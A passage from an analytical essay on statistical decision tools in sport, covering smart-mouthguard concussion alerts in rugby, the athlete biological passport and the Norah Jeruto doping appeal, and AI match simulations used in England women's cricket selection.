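World Rugby announced in October 2023 that the alerts would start that month at WXV, a women's international competition, and become part of the HIA in January 2024. The announcement did not give the thresholds for triggering an alert, and accounts of the early ones differ. The Washington Post reported 50 g and 3,500 rad/s² for WXV, where one match produced four alerts, and 60 g and 4,000 rad/s² for the 2024 Women's Six Nations. World Rugby's 2025 update gives 55 g at first and 65 g after WXV, with 4,500 rad/s² throughout. For men, the newspaper reported 70 g at the 2024 Six Nations, while Allan and colleagues give 75 g. Later sources consistently give 75 g for men, 65 g for women and 4,500 rad/s² for both.

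To trigger an alert, an impact has to exceed both the linear and the rotational limit. The Washington Post says so explicitly, and Allan and colleagues call the threshold "combined". News reports that mention only the 75 g limit are therefore misleading, since a 90 g blow that hardly turns the head triggers no alert. That could matter if hits to the centre of the head predict concussion better than hits that rotate it, as a study reported in ABC News' *Hits to center of head are more predictive of concussions for athletes* (2026) found. Haughey, Tierney and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond protection* that several smaller impacts can also add up to an alert, but World Rugby's descriptions mention only single events.

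In February 2024, in the opening match of Super Rugby, a southern-hemisphere club competition, the data reached the doctors late and players went off for assessments at the wrong times (RNZ, 2024). The Chiefs lost Anton Lienert-Brown near the end of the match, which they won 33–29. Their coach, Clayton McMillan, complained to RNZ that decisions about substitutions "got taken away from us". Scott Barrett, the captain of the Crusaders, called the alerts "a step too far" (eNCA, 2024). Super Rugby dropped immediate removal for the following weekend.

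World Rugby made a similar change for the whole elite game from 8 March. After an alert, a doctor would check the player on the field, and the player would leave at once only if the doctor had concerns. A player who stayed on still had to take HIA1 at half-time or full-time, and HIA2 and HIA3 after that. World Rugby called the change interim and attributed it to weak signals in some stadiums, not to the mouthguards. Its own specification allowed late data, because it recommends that the data reach the doctor within 30 seconds but requires only that they arrive within five minutes of the end of each half.

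When an alert arrives late, it makes sense to let a doctor check the player on the field before he leaves in the middle of a different passage of play. But the change risks missing concussions, because the alerts are meant for players who show no signs of one, and a quick check on the field is poorly suited to finding those cases. A player cleared by the doctor in the fifth minute could play for another 35 minutes before anyone tested his memory in a quiet room.

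By August 2025, players were again removed immediately after an alert. BBC's *Flashing mouthguards to indicate HIA at World Cup* (2025) describes an alert as triggering a mandatory 12-minute assessment. It also reports that, to address the delay, mouthguards at the Women's Rugby World Cup that month flashed red to alert the referee, who then stopped play. The men's autumn internationals used the flashing mouthguards in November. TNT Sports' *What are smart mouthguards in rugby union* (2025) reports that when the mouthguard of South Africa prop Gerhard Steenekamp flashed during the match against Italy, his team's medical staff at first resisted taking him off, but the match-day doctor overruled them.

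The mouthguards are still part of the HIA in 2026. Players can now choose a thinner retainer that has the same sensors but protects the teeth less, according to *Head Acceleration Event Exposure during Pre-Season Training in Elite Men's Rugby Union* (2026). An alert is enough to take a player off the field for 12 minutes, and it triggers a review of whether the player can return. Doctors decide that from their own examination, and the sensor reading plays no part in the diagnosis.

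### Why the limit is 75 g and not 24 g

Allan and colleagues studied the top men's and women's leagues in England in the 2022/23 season, before the alerts existed. Of the 544 men and 255 women who agreed to take part and received a mouthguard, 250 men and 132 women provided data. The men's mouthguards recorded 38,842 impacts in 1,865 player-matches (one player in one match), and the women's recorded 8,899 in 807. Doctors removed men wearing the mouthguards for HIA1 30 times and women 8 times. The researchers used match video to identify the impact that led to each removal, then compared these impacts with randomly chosen ones that hadn't led to a removal.

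The impacts that led to the men's removals averaged 54.9 g, compared with 14.4 g for the others. The researchers then looked for the cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity, a common definition of the statistically best cut-off. For linear acceleration in men, it was 24.3 g. The last column below is calculated from their data.

| Limit for men | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per player-match |
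|---|---|---|---|
| 24.3 g | 88.9% | 88.7% | 2.4 |
| 1,960 rad/s² | 85.2% | 89.2% | 2.2 |
| 4,500 rad/s² | 40.7% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| 75 g | 11.1% | 100% (rounded) | Almost none |

The sensitivities correspond to flagging 24 of 27 men at 24.3 g and 3 of 27 at 75 g (three of the 30 removals were repeats). Because an alert requires both limits to be met, the current system would have flagged at most 3 of the 27 men and at most 1 of the 8 women.

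A 24 g threshold would set off too many alerts to be practical. Men in the study had about 21 recorded impacts each per match. At a specificity of 88.7%, 11.3% of the impacts that did not lead to a removal would have set off an alert, or 2.4 per player-match. That is roughly 95 to 110 alerts in a match with 40 to 46 players taking part. Allan and colleagues also predict more than 100, based on an earlier count of impacts per hour. At 12 minutes each, 100 assessments would take 20 hours of doctors' time. Only about one alert in 165 would have been for an impact that led to a removal, because removals are even rarer than the football injuries discussed earlier.

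The cut-off of 24 g is "best" only if a percentage point of sensitivity is worth the same as a percentage point of specificity. There were about 1,300 other impacts for every removal, so weighting them equally means accepting up to 1,300 false alarms to catch one more removal, which is more than doctors, coaches or players would accept.

Allan and colleagues give two reasons for tolerating a much less sensitive limit. First, frequent false alarms would overwhelm the medical staff and disrupt matches until players and coaches rejected the system. Second, the people watching the match should notice many of the impacts that the mouthguards don't flag.

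The first reason is convincing, and the Super Rugby row suggests that even a few badly timed removals can reduce support for the system. The second is weaker, because World Rugby introduced the alerts to catch concussions that people overlook, and noticing other concussions doesn't help with those. But the 11.1% doesn't measure how well the alerts catch overlooked concussions, since people ordered every removal in the study without the help of an alert. The share of overlooked concussions that follow an impact above 75 g is unknown. It could be below 11% if players who show no signs tend to have taken lighter blows.

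There were also many possible limits between 24 g and 75 g. A rotational limit of 4,500 rad/s² on its own would have caught 11 of the 27 men, with four or five false alarms per match. Éanna Falvey, World Rugby's chief medical officer, told The Washington Post that about one extra alert per game was ideal. The limits follow from that allowance for interruptions. Tierney, Tucker and colleagues (2025) state in *Peak Power* that World Rugby based its limits on how often such impacts occur in matches, without a direct link to suspected or confirmed concussions.

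A budget is a legitimate way to set a threshold if the people who bear the risk have a say in it and know its consequences. Players do have a say, since their international union has representatives on the working group that advises World Rugby. It is less clear that they could know the consequences. Allan and colleagues published their results in November 2024, ten months after the limits took effect, and acknowledge that the research behind the change had not been published before. Falvey is a co-author of both studies, so some of the people who evaluated the data also work for the body that chose the limits. To their credit, the researchers call the limits sub-optimal and report the 11.1%.

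World Rugby could also have varied the response according to the force of the impact. The on-field check introduced in March 2024 made each alert less disruptive, which would have justified a lower limit, but World Rugby left the limit unchanged. An impact of 45 g might not justify taking a player off, yet it could prompt a doctor to watch the replay. This might help considerably, because a later review of match video found signs of concussion in two-thirds of the cases that people had missed.

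### How far the data can be trusted

The models in both studies predict removal for assessment, not concussion. Some players whom doctors removed had no concussion, and some who stayed on may have had one. A model that predicts removals well has partly learned what makes pitchside doctors worry. Allan and colleagues chose this outcome because the alert is meant to trigger an assessment, not a diagnosis, and because it gave them more cases. But predicting removals doesn't show how many concussions the alerts catch. Research on diagnosed cases is at an early stage. *Biomechanical Profiles of Diagnosed Concussions in Rugby Union* (2026) describes itself as the first case-level analysis of mouthguard data on confirmed concussions in professional under-21 academy rugby.

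The researchers attributed each removal to either the last impact before the player went off or the most significant one in the moments before. This probably exaggerates how well force predicts removal, because if a player had taken several blows, the rule could favour the hardest.

The best cut-off can change with the sample of impacts. Tierney and colleagues analysed what appear to be the same 30 men's removals with a different sample of other impacts, and the best cut-off rose from 24.3 g to 30.6 g. Sensitivity was almost unchanged at 86.7%, while specificity rose to 93.9%. Applying that specificity to the impacts in the earlier study would cut false alarms from 2.4 to about 1.3 per player-match.

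The women's results are based on eight removals. At 26 g, sensitivity was 100% (8 of 8). Two of the ten statistical models failed to produce a result, and only one found a significant predictor, rotational acceleration, with an odds ratio that could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 59. In Tierney and colleagues' data on 28 women's removals, sensitivity at the best linear acceleration cut-off was lower, at 85.7%. They propose replacing the current measures with peak power, the highest rate at which an impact transfers energy to the head, because it was associated with removals in both sexes. In the women's data, though, linear acceleration had a slightly higher AUC than peak power (0.947 against 0.923).

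A more basic objection to any single limit is that people have individual thresholds for injury. Kristy Arbogast, who directs concussion research at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told The Washington Post that these thresholds may depend on age, sex, genetics and medical history. Arbogast worried mainly that parents and coaches would take the absence of an alert to mean that a child is fine. Professional teams could make the same mistake. With limits this high, the lack of an alert is hardly any evidence that a player is unhurt.

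### What the alerts have found

Six Nations Rugby's *Wider use of 'smart mouthguards' paints clearer picture for World Rugby* reports that the mouthguards produced 66 alerts in 99 matches in the first half of 2024, or about one for every 1,421 impacts. This ratio shows that alerts are rare and that World Rugby kept them within its limit. The article also takes it as a sign that the system is accurately identifying serious impacts, but an alarm that picked one impact in 1,421 at random would have the same ratio.

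RugbyPass' *World Rugby reveal plans to improve tech for identifying concussion* (2024) reported that there were 13 alerts at the 2024 men's Six Nations, and that three of the players failed the assessment that followed. That is 23%, a respectable share for this kind of alarm, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. Judging the benefit also requires knowing how many of the three would have stayed on without an alert, and how many of the other ten turned out to have a concussion at HIA2 or HIA3. World Rugby already records every assessment in a central database, so it could publish both figures.

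Alerts have been rarer than intended in women's club rugby. World Rugby's 2025 update reports 15 alerts in 72 matches, about one every five matches, when the aim was one every two. The limit of 65 g was based on the hardest international matches, and club players rarely reach it. The update therefore lowers the limit to 55 g for the women's domestic game and leaves the rotational limit unchanged.

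The shortfall points to a problem with setting limits by how rare an impact is. Women have about as many concussions as men, according to World Rugby, but fewer and lighter head impacts. They seem to get concussed at "much lower magnitudes", according to Sky Sports' *Women's Rugby World Cup*. If a fixed share of impacts triggers an alert, women get fewer alerts than men for the same number of concussions. A limit based on injuries would avoid this, but would require data on women that researchers don't yet have.

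### The cost of refusing, and who sees the readings

Sources disagree on whether the mouthguard is compulsory because the rule is ambiguous. Players may refuse to wear one, but a player without it who takes a blow that could have caused a concussion must leave the match for good, without a 12-minute assessment. Taipei Times (2025) reported that about 85% of elite men wear it. At the 2025 Women's World Cup, every player wore one except two with dental braces. According to the BBC, some players refuse for medical reasons, while others worry about their data or don't want a Bluetooth unit in their mouth.

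World Rugby argues that players without the device lack the protection of the alerts, so doctors should treat them more conservatively. But once a doctor has seen the blow, an alert adds nothing, and the memory and balance tests work just as well on a player without sensors. The rule makes more sense as a way to get players to wear the device. Falvey has compared the mouthguards to covid vaccination, which benefits everyone when enough people take part, and said the aim is a data set big enough for meaningful decisions.

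The goal is reasonable, and the rule doesn't endanger anyone's health, since staying off after a suspected concussion is safer, but it can harm a player's career. *Smart Mouthguards and Contact Sport* (2024), a paper on data ethics, argues that stars will feel pressure to wear the device because their teams need them, and that players whose place is insecure will feel it because they don't want to give the club a reason to replace them. It also suggests that players without the device may hesitate to tackle. These pressures make consent doubtful for a player who objects to the device, though not for one who is indifferent to it.

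According to the same paper, the readings go mainly to the player's team and, if the player consents, to World Rugby, which receives them without names for research. A player can therefore withhold the readings from the researchers but still has to share them with the employer. World Rugby said in 2023 that the data would help coaches adapt drills and training load to each player, so coaches are among the intended users. The flashing light also shows opponents, spectators and television viewers that a player has taken a dangerous blow. This publicity seems acceptable because it speeds up the player's removal and reveals nothing about the result of the examination.

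A record of every impact over several seasons is more sensitive. It could help a player's doctors long after the player retires. The ethics paper warns that it could also count against the player in contracts and insurance, as a "high risk" injury label might, but reports no case of either. It suggests a moratorium on insurers using the data, like the ones some countries have for genetic tests. Removing names gives players limited protection, because there are few elite players and someone who knows the matches could identify them. World Rugby also shares data with the NFL, the American football league.

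In its 2025 update, World Rugby outlines a further use of the readings. This would involve ranking players by their exposure to head impacts, setting a threshold above which they count as outliers, and having clubs manage the outliers individually to reduce their exposure. World Rugby says the threshold would be based on statistical methods, "not clinical predictive value, since this is not yet known". Exceeding it may justify less contact in training, but not a lower contract offer, since a player might rank high simply because the club picked him every week.

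## The athlete biological passport

The athlete biological passport is an electronic record of an athlete's blood and urine values over several years. Anti-doping bodies have used it since 2009 to catch doping that ordinary laboratory tests miss, and a flag in the passport can lead to a four-year ban. Ordinary tests can miss erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, because it leaves traces for only a short time. They can also miss an athlete who stores her own blood and reinfuses it before a race, because she takes no foreign substance. Both methods disturb the blood's normal values, and the disturbance can last after the traces of EPO are gone.

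The International Testing Agency's *ABP Quick Guide* (2026), written for athletes, adds that the passport can reveal the effects of substances that laboratories can't yet identify. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* (2022) credits it with detecting more than 180 doping violations. This count is weak evidence of how well the passport works, because nobody knows how many dopers it has missed.

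### From a population range to a personal one

The passport has modules for blood, steroids and growth hormone. In the blood module, two values can trigger a flag. One is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The other is the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin with the percentage of reticulocytes, or young red cells:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage).

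When an athlete stops taking EPO, her haemoglobin stays high for a while but her body makes few new red cells, so the score rises. After she loses blood, her haemoglobin is low and her body makes many new cells, so the score falls. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2023/A/10180 World Athletics (WA) v. Norah Jeruto* (2025) concerns a steeplechaser who had 141 g/L of haemoglobin and 3.06% reticulocytes in March 2021. Her score was 36, which the federation's experts read as a sign that someone had drawn blood from her.

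The software that checks these values is called the Adaptive Model. It is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from what researchers know about a large group and updates this with each sample from the athlete. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose haemoglobin averages 135 g/L among comparable women, their usual levels differ with a standard deviation of 8, and each woman varies around her own level with a standard deviation of 5. After n samples,

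estimated usual level = (135/8² + sum of her values/5²) / (1/8² + n/5²)

99% range for the next sample = estimated level ± 2.58 × √[5² + 1/(1/8² + n/5²)].

For a runner whose samples average 128 g/L, the range develops like this:

| Samples so far | Estimated usual level | Range for the next sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 111–159 |
| 1 | 130 | 113–147 |
| 5 | 129 | 114–143 |
| 20 | 128 | 115–141 |

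A value of 150 would be within her range for the first sample but outside it for any later one. After about five samples the range hardly narrows, because most of the remaining spread is her own day-to-day variation. The real model also accounts for sex, age, ethnic origin, type of sport and altitude, according to *Athlete biological passport* (2024).

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the threshold for all sports. The model flags a value in the top or bottom 0.5% of what it predicts for the athlete when she is healthy and clean. Under the current version of WADA's *International Standard for Results Management*, it also flags a sequence of up to five values that would occur by chance at most once in 1,000 cases. From January 2027, an unusual sequence will only lead the passport's administrators to consider a review.

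### What happens after a flag

A flag is not enough for a charge. In the Athletics Integrity Unit's *World Athletics v Kibet Koech* (2026), a tribunal described it as "a trigger requiring an expert interpretation". The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, which takes effect on 1 January, keeps the main steps of the present procedure:

1. The Athlete Passport Management Unit, which administers the passport, sends it to an expert, normally within seven days. The expert doesn't know whose passport it is and rates it "normal", "suspicious", "likely doping" or "likely medical condition".
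2. If the rating is "likely doping", two more experts review the same data without seeing the first expert's comments. The case goes forward only if all three choose "likely doping".
3. The unit compiles a documentation package, still without the athlete's name, and the three experts sign a joint report on it.
4. The athlete receives the package and the report, and can explain the values.
5. The same experts consider the explanation. By now they probably know who the athlete is. If they still agree unanimously, the anti-doping body charges the athlete and must suspend her provisionally.
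6. A hearing panel decides whether she broke the rules.
7. Either side can appeal.

To choose "likely doping", an expert must find either that doping is highly likely and a natural or medical cause unlikely, or that doping is likely and such a cause highly unlikely. The unit can also request a review without a flag, for instance because of a tip-off, but the expert must then find doping highly likely and a natural or medical cause highly unlikely.

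If the experts disagree, the usual result is more testing. But the anti-doping body can still pursue the case by using the passport together with other evidence.

At the hearing, the anti-doping body must prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". This standard lies between the balance of probability used in most civil cases and the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal ones. An athlete who relies on a fact, such as an illness, only has to show that it is more likely than not to be true. Nobody who investigated the case may sit on the panel. In athletics, international athletes and the federation have 30 days to appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

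After that, an athlete can ask the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to set the award aside. Sportlegis' *SFT 4A_682/2024* (2025) describes a former Russian biathlete who did so. The court ruled in May 2025 on a case involving blood samples from 2010 to 2014, too late for a ban to have much effect on his racing, though the outcome could still affect medals from that period.

This procedure applies a fairly loose statistical threshold first, then a strict human review. A false flag usually does little harm to a clean athlete, because an expert just reviews the numbers and perhaps requests another test. The procedure works less well between the charge and the hearing, when a provisional suspension already keeps the athlete from competing and only the three experts have judged her case.

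### How Norah Jeruto won

Jeruto, who lives in Kenya and represents Kazakhstan, was the 2022 world champion in the 3,000 metres steeplechase. The model flagged her passport after a sample in May 2020. The experts suspected that she had withdrawn blood that spring. This is not against the rules, so they recommended more tests. In June 2022 they concluded from 32 samples that she had very probably used EPO in September and October 2020. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, charged and suspended her in April 2023.

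She attributed her low haemoglobin in the springs of 2020 and 2021 to bleeding from stomach ulcers, and her high haemoglobin in autumn 2020 to covid that August. The federation's disciplinary tribunal acquitted her in October 2023, after she had been suspended for nearly seven months. World Athletics lost its appeal in June 2024, and the court published its reasons nine months later.

Jeruto accepted that her values were abnormal. She disputed the experts' interpretation of the model's results, not the model itself, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport sided with her for several reasons.

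Some of her evidence dated from before she knew that anyone suspected her, when she had no reason to invent it. She had photographed a box of medicine for respiratory illness on 21 August 2020 and declared the medicine on a doping control form two weeks later. World Athletics replied that her name was missing from the clinic's register. But the outpatient register may have been incomplete, since on one day that month it listed only two patients while the clinic's laboratory recorded nine. The federation had also searched for "Jeruto", one of her given names, instead of her surname, Tanui.

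Her blood results were also more consistent with an infection than with EPO. The share of her reticulocytes that were very immature rose from 6.6% in July to 17.1% in early September, an increase of about 160%, while her reticulocyte percentage rose by only a third. Her expert cited a placebo-controlled trial of small EPO doses in which the two measures rose by similar amounts, 58% and 51%. The experts for World Athletics could not explain the difference. Her white blood cell count in September was also the lowest in all 32 samples, which is consistent with a viral infection.

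Finally, World Athletics could not convincingly explain why she would have doped at that time. The experts first suggested that she was preparing for races in November, but she ran only one, a minor local race, and did badly. One expert then suggested that she had taken small doses for training. The court objected that this explanation "can always be invoked with any abnormal blood values".

The weakest part of the award is the finding that her covid was serious. The experts seemed to agree that only a severe infection could have raised her haemoglobin so much. She had no positive test and no hospital record. She told the first tribunal that she had tested negative, then told the court that nobody had tested her. The court found the severity of her illness "difficult to opine on", but inferred that it was serious because she went to the clinic and took time off from training, which many people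 with mild covid also did. However, World Athletics had the burden of proof, so the court could have doubted that her illness was severe and still found EPO use unproven.

By contrast, the Eastleigh Voice's *CAS releases full arbitral award detailing Rhonex Kipruto’s doping violation* reports that the court upheld the Kenyan distance runner's six-year ban. The experts had found several abnormalities between 2018 and 2022, including very high haemoglobin and unusual swings in reticulocytes. Illness can explain a few weeks of abnormal values much more easily than it can explain abnormalities over four years.

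### Does the prosecution need a story?

When it acquitted Jeruto, the court relied on earlier awards that require a plausible "doping scenario" in addition to abnormal values. One of them calls such values "a necessary but not a sufficient proof". It also says that a high value just before a major race is more incriminating than the same value in the off-season, just as DNA evidence counts for more if the suspect was near the crime.

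WADA's 2027 standard defines the experts' task differently. In a new comment, WADA tells them not to assume how an athlete doped and allows them to conclude "likely doping" without a specific scenario. WADA justifies this by pointing out, correctly, that athletes also use EPO for training and that "doping is not always logical". But if experts no longer need a scenario, an athlete has less to disprove and less against which to test their reasoning. The comment governs the experts' opinions, not what a hearing panel must find, so it doesn't clearly overturn the court's approach. A future case will probably have to settle whether it does.

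The new standard also bars disclosure of the experts' initial comments in legal proceedings. WADA describes these comments as informal and often based on incomplete information, which is a fair reason to give them little weight but not a good reason to hide them. If an expert first wrote "suspicious" and moved to "likely doping" after a call with two colleagues, the athlete's lawyer would want to ask what changed. Jeruto benefited from showing that the experts had changed their theory, but she could show this from their joint reports and testimony, which the new rule doesn't cover.

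### False alarms and missed doping

A clean athlete who gives enough samples may well be flagged. If each sample has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, an athlete with 32 samples, as many as Jeruto had, has a chance of more than one in four of being flagged at least once. That figure covers only haemoglobin, and the OFF-score increases it.

A false flag does little harm as long as nobody mistakes the 99% for the probability of doping. As with injury flags, a low base rate makes many flags wrong. If 20 of 1,000 samples come from recent dopers and the model catches half of them, only about half its flags are right. The Court of Arbitration for Sport quotes a warning against misreading the 99% this way, but the mistake persists. A scale in *Athlete biological passport* labels results of 99.8% to 99.9% "practically proved doping", although these percentages describe how unusual a value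 would be in a clean athlete.

*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (2019) offers a rare test of how much the experts improve on the model, because the researchers knew who had doped. Two evaluators from a passport management unit independently rated 47 passports from a trial in which some cyclists received EPO and others a placebo. Both evaluators had a sensitivity of 91.3%. One raised no false alarms, and the other rated a single placebo passport "suspicious".

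The sensitivity counts "suspicious" ratings as detections, although in practice they lead to more tests, not to a charge. Judging by the percentages, 23 cyclists had received EPO, and one evaluator rated only 14 of their passports positive (61%) and the other 15 (65%). Neither evaluator rated a clean cyclist positive, but there were only about 24 clean cyclists, so the true rate of false accusations by a single evaluator could still be as high as 14%.

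Requiring three experts to agree lowers this rate, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. If each expert wrongly accused one clean athlete in 24, independent errors would lead all three to accuse the same clean athlete only once in about 14,000 cases. But the experts look at the same numbers and have similar training, so an unusual illness that misleads one of them will often mislead the others.

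The requirement also lets more dopers escape, particularly those who take small doses. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* (2018) lists low sensitivity to small EPO doses among the passport's limitations. A system that can end careers should probably err in this direction, even though clean rivals lose prize money to dopers whom the experts couldn't agree on.

### Altitude, illness and genes

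Living at altitude stimulates red cell production, which raises the concentration of haemoglobin in the blood. The concentration also rises when an athlete has less fluid in her blood. The model's allowance for altitude is crude. *Athlete biological passport* describes three bands, the highest of which covers everything above 1,730 metres, so a runner who moves from a camp at 1,800 metres to one at 2,800 stays in the same band. Experts can allow for such a move if they know about it, and they can ask for training and competition schedules. In Jeruto's case, they rejected altitude as an explanation because she had already lived at altitude for six months.

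*Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a 2021 review, examined influences of this kind and judged the passport "rather robust" at setting individual limits. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* still describes them as one of the passport's main limitations. Both judgments can be right, because the limits can work well for most athletes and still be wrong for someone with a rare condition, and an athlete accused on the basis of a passport is likely to claim such a condition.

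*Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* (2024) defends an athlete of this kind, a banned medallist with a variant of uncertain significance in a gene that affects red blood cells. Only two of his 43 haemoglobin values were outside his personal range, and one of those followed a legal blood donation. A clean athlete has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag in the other 42 values, so the remaining outlier is not remarkable by itself. But two reticulocyte values were also outliers, and experts consider the pattern and timing of outliers as well as their number.

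The paper also stresses that none of his values was outside the normal range for the population. This is a weak defence, because the passport exists to detect values that are unusual for the athlete, even if they would be normal for somebody else. The gene variant is a better argument, but only if someone can show that it causes the changes in his blood, not just that he carries it.

Access to doctors affects who can make such an argument. A cyclist whose team physician records every cold can document an illness within an hour, while Jeruto had a photograph on her phone and needed two American professors to interpret her blood results. The court made allowance for the scarcity of covid tests in rural Kenya in 2020, but another panel might have insisted on medical records.

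### Experts who know there was a flag

The experts don't know the athlete's name, but they usually know that the model has flagged the passport. Automation bias may therefore predispose them to find something suspicious. As a safeguard, WADA keeps the first expert's comments from the other two. But they can guess the first expert's opinion, because in the normal procedure a passport reaches them only if the first expert has chosen "likely doping". The management unit could prevent this by mixing in passports that nobody suspects.

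The anti-doping body can also give the experts background information, including intelligence that incriminates the athlete. Some background, such as a race calendar, helps them interpret a haemoglobin peak. But a tip from an informant has no bearing on what a blood value means, and an expert who has read it is no longer judging only the blood. It would be safer to obtain the experts' opinion first and let the hearing panel weigh the tip separately.

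The athlete's explanation then goes to the same experts who signed the report against her. In Jeruto's case they rejected her explanation, and one of them, Giuseppe D'Onofrio, testified for World Athletics. People usually review objections less well when their own published conclusions are at issue, so a fourth expert who had not seen the joint report would be a stronger check.

The members of the hearing panel are therefore the first reviewers independent of both the model and the experts, and they may struggle with the science. The tribunal that acquitted Jeruto wrote that, in hindsight, it would have wanted more help understanding the experts' disagreements. On appeal, the opposing experts questioned each other's explanations in joint sessions. That probably helped, and the court's reasoning about her blood is much more specific than the tribunal's.

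### Passports based on results

Because small doses of EPO may escape the blood passport, some researchers have looked at performance instead. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* builds on a simple relation between how hard an athlete works and how long she can keep it up. Critical power is roughly the highest power she can sustain without steadily tiring. Above it, she draws on a limited reserve of work:

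time to exhaustion = reserve / (power − critical power).

A cyclist with a critical power of 400 watts and a reserve of 20,000 joules can hold 450 watts for 400 seconds. If he holds it for 500 seconds the next month and his reserve hasn't changed, his critical power has risen to 410 watts. A performance passport could work like the blood passport by estimating his personal range from earlier rides and flagging an implausible jump.

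In the example, a rise of only 2.5% in critical power extends the ride by 25%, so the method could in principle detect small physiological gains. But a power meter that reads 2% too high would extend it almost as much, to 486 seconds. Wind, pacing and shoes similarly affect running times. Athletes also train to improve their performance, whereas few have an innocent reason to want a sudden change in their reticulocytes. A young rider who has trained well over the winter may look much like a doper, and a doper can avoid a flag by not riding flat out until an important race.

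An implausible result could still be a good reason to test someone next week. It might also justify an expert review, because WADA's rules allow experts to examine a passport based on data that the Adaptive Model does not use. It would be a far weaker sole basis for a ban than Jeruto's blood values, which everyone agreed were abnormal but did not prove that she had doped.

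## Performance predictions in selection and recruitment

A coach can usually leave a player out of the team without having to convince anyone, whereas an anti-doping body must convince three experts and a hearing panel to ban an athlete for her blood values. Coaches and recruiters now use models for their choices too. These models predict future performance, which is harder to determine than an injury or a blood transfusion because it depends on teammates, opponents and the coach's own plans.

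### How England's cricketers simulated Australia

In May 2024 Jon Lewis, then head coach of England's women, said that artificial intelligence (AI) had helped him choose players for the 2023 Ashes, the series against Australia. *England Women turn to AI to aid borderline team selections* (Baynes, 2024) reports that he sent possible line-ups to PSi, a London company, which ran about 250,000 simulated matches for each. Lewis had come across PSi while coaching in the Indian women's league. *Cricket and artificial intelligence* (Wilde, 2025) reports that most teams in that league and its men's equivalent already used AI in this way.

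Wilde identifies one of the choices, made for a one-day international in Bristol. Lewis picked the spin bowler Sarah Glenn ahead of Charlie Dean, a spinner with more experience and better overall figures. But Glenn conceded fewer boundaries (hits worth four or six runs) in the middle of an innings, when Australia liked to score them.

A cricket simulator typically works ball by ball. For each ball, it estimates the chances of a wicket, no run, a single, a four and so on, given the bowler, the batter and the stage of the match. It then draws one result at random according to those chances and updates the score. A simulated one-day match takes up to 600 balls. The simulator plays many matches, and the share that England win is their estimated chance of winning. For the one-day matches of 2023, PSi put Australia's chance of winning at 70% and England's at 30%, and Lewis looked for line-ups that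 narrowed the gap.

Running so many matches makes the count very precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

√[p × (1 − p) / n],

where p is the share of wins and n the number of matches. With 30% and 250,000 matches, it is about 0.09 percentage points. But this describes only how closely the count matches the model's own assumptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that Glenn had conceded boundaries from 8% of 600 balls and Dean from 10% of 600. Two equally good bowlers would differ by at least that much nearly a quarter of the time, through luck alone. If the difference is luck, all 250,000 matches contain the same mistake. Lewis knew about this weakness, and told Wisden that what was missing was good historical data on the women's game.

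### What a drawn series can show

In Bristol, Glenn conceded one four in seven overs (42 balls), and England won by two wickets. At the invented rates, a bowler who concedes boundaries from 8% of balls would concede at most one in 42 balls about 14% of the time, and a bowler who concedes them from 10% would do so about 7% of the time. The result is only mild evidence that Glenn was the better choice, and nobody knows how Dean would have bowled.

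It is unclear which match Lewis was referring to. Baynes quotes him linking the choice to the Twenty20 series, the shortest format, not the one-day matches. Lewis mentioned "a couple of selections" to Wisden, so he may have meant more than one.

England lost the Test match, won both of the shorter series 2–1 and drew the Ashes. A team with a 30% chance of winning each match wins at least two out of three about 22% of the time. If better selection raised its chance to 35%, it would do so about 28% of the time, so a 2–1 win is weak evidence that selection improved. To detect an improvement of five percentage points reliably, researchers would need roughly 1,400 matches with the tool and 1,400 without it. England played 73 matches during Jon Lewis's 28 months in charge, according to the England and Wales Cricket Board's statement *Jon Lewis leaves role as England Women's Head Coach*. At that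 rate, the study would take almost 90 years.

Fortune (2024) draws a similar conclusion about rugby from too little evidence. It credits tools from Prospect, apparently the same company, with taking Leicester Tigers from near relegation in 2019 to the English title in 2022, but the club also hired a new head coach in 2020.

PSi could provide much better evidence by publishing forecasts that it made before matches. It has clients in several leagues, so it could soon check the forecasts' calibration over hundreds of matches. Even good calibration would not be enough for selection, because a model can forecast results well by accounting for Australia's strength and still be useless for choosing between Glenn and Dean. The closest available test would compare PSi's forecasts for individual bowlers with the runs they went on to concede.

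### Who answers when the team loses

In January 2025, England lost all seven matches in Australia, and the series 16–0 on points. Three months earlier, they had gone out of the Twenty20 World Cup in the group stage. *Jon Lewis leaves role as England Women's head coach* (Baynes, 2025) reports that Lewis left in March, during a review of the defeat. The board's statement said he had "left his role", while *England women's coach pays the price for Ashes calamity* (2025) calls it a dismissal. That article describes Australia as stronger, smarter and physically sharper, and doesn't mention the simulations.

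If England had still had a 30% chance of winning each of the six shorter matches, they would have lost all six about 12% of the time, so the whitewash is no better a test of the software than the draw was.

Lewis lost his job over the results, as coaches usually do. This kind of accountability does little for a player who was left out, because a coach who drops the wrong player faces no questions if the team wins, but may be sacked after a sound choice if it loses. It would have helped Dean more if Lewis had been required to explain his choice using what he knew on the morning of the match.

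He could probably have done so. He said he looked first at who was playing well, already wanted both players, and used the simulations as "one small part" of selection. That is close to good human review, since he had his own opinion and was free to ignore the output. But when a coach can't otherwise separate two players, even a small part can decide which one is selected.

It is harder to tell who is responsible for a decision when analysts decide which qualities matter. Wilde describes how the England men's data department, led by Stafford Murray, studied the bowling speeds needed to succeed in Australia. James Anderson, England's most successful bowler, was no longer reaching that threshold, and the research strengthened the case for steering him into retirement. The selectors picked the side, but they had not done the research themselves. If they can't explain such research, the analyst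 has made the decision without having to defend it. The selector who tells the player should therefore be able to say why speed matters so much in Australia and what the research leaves out, such as accuracy or swing.

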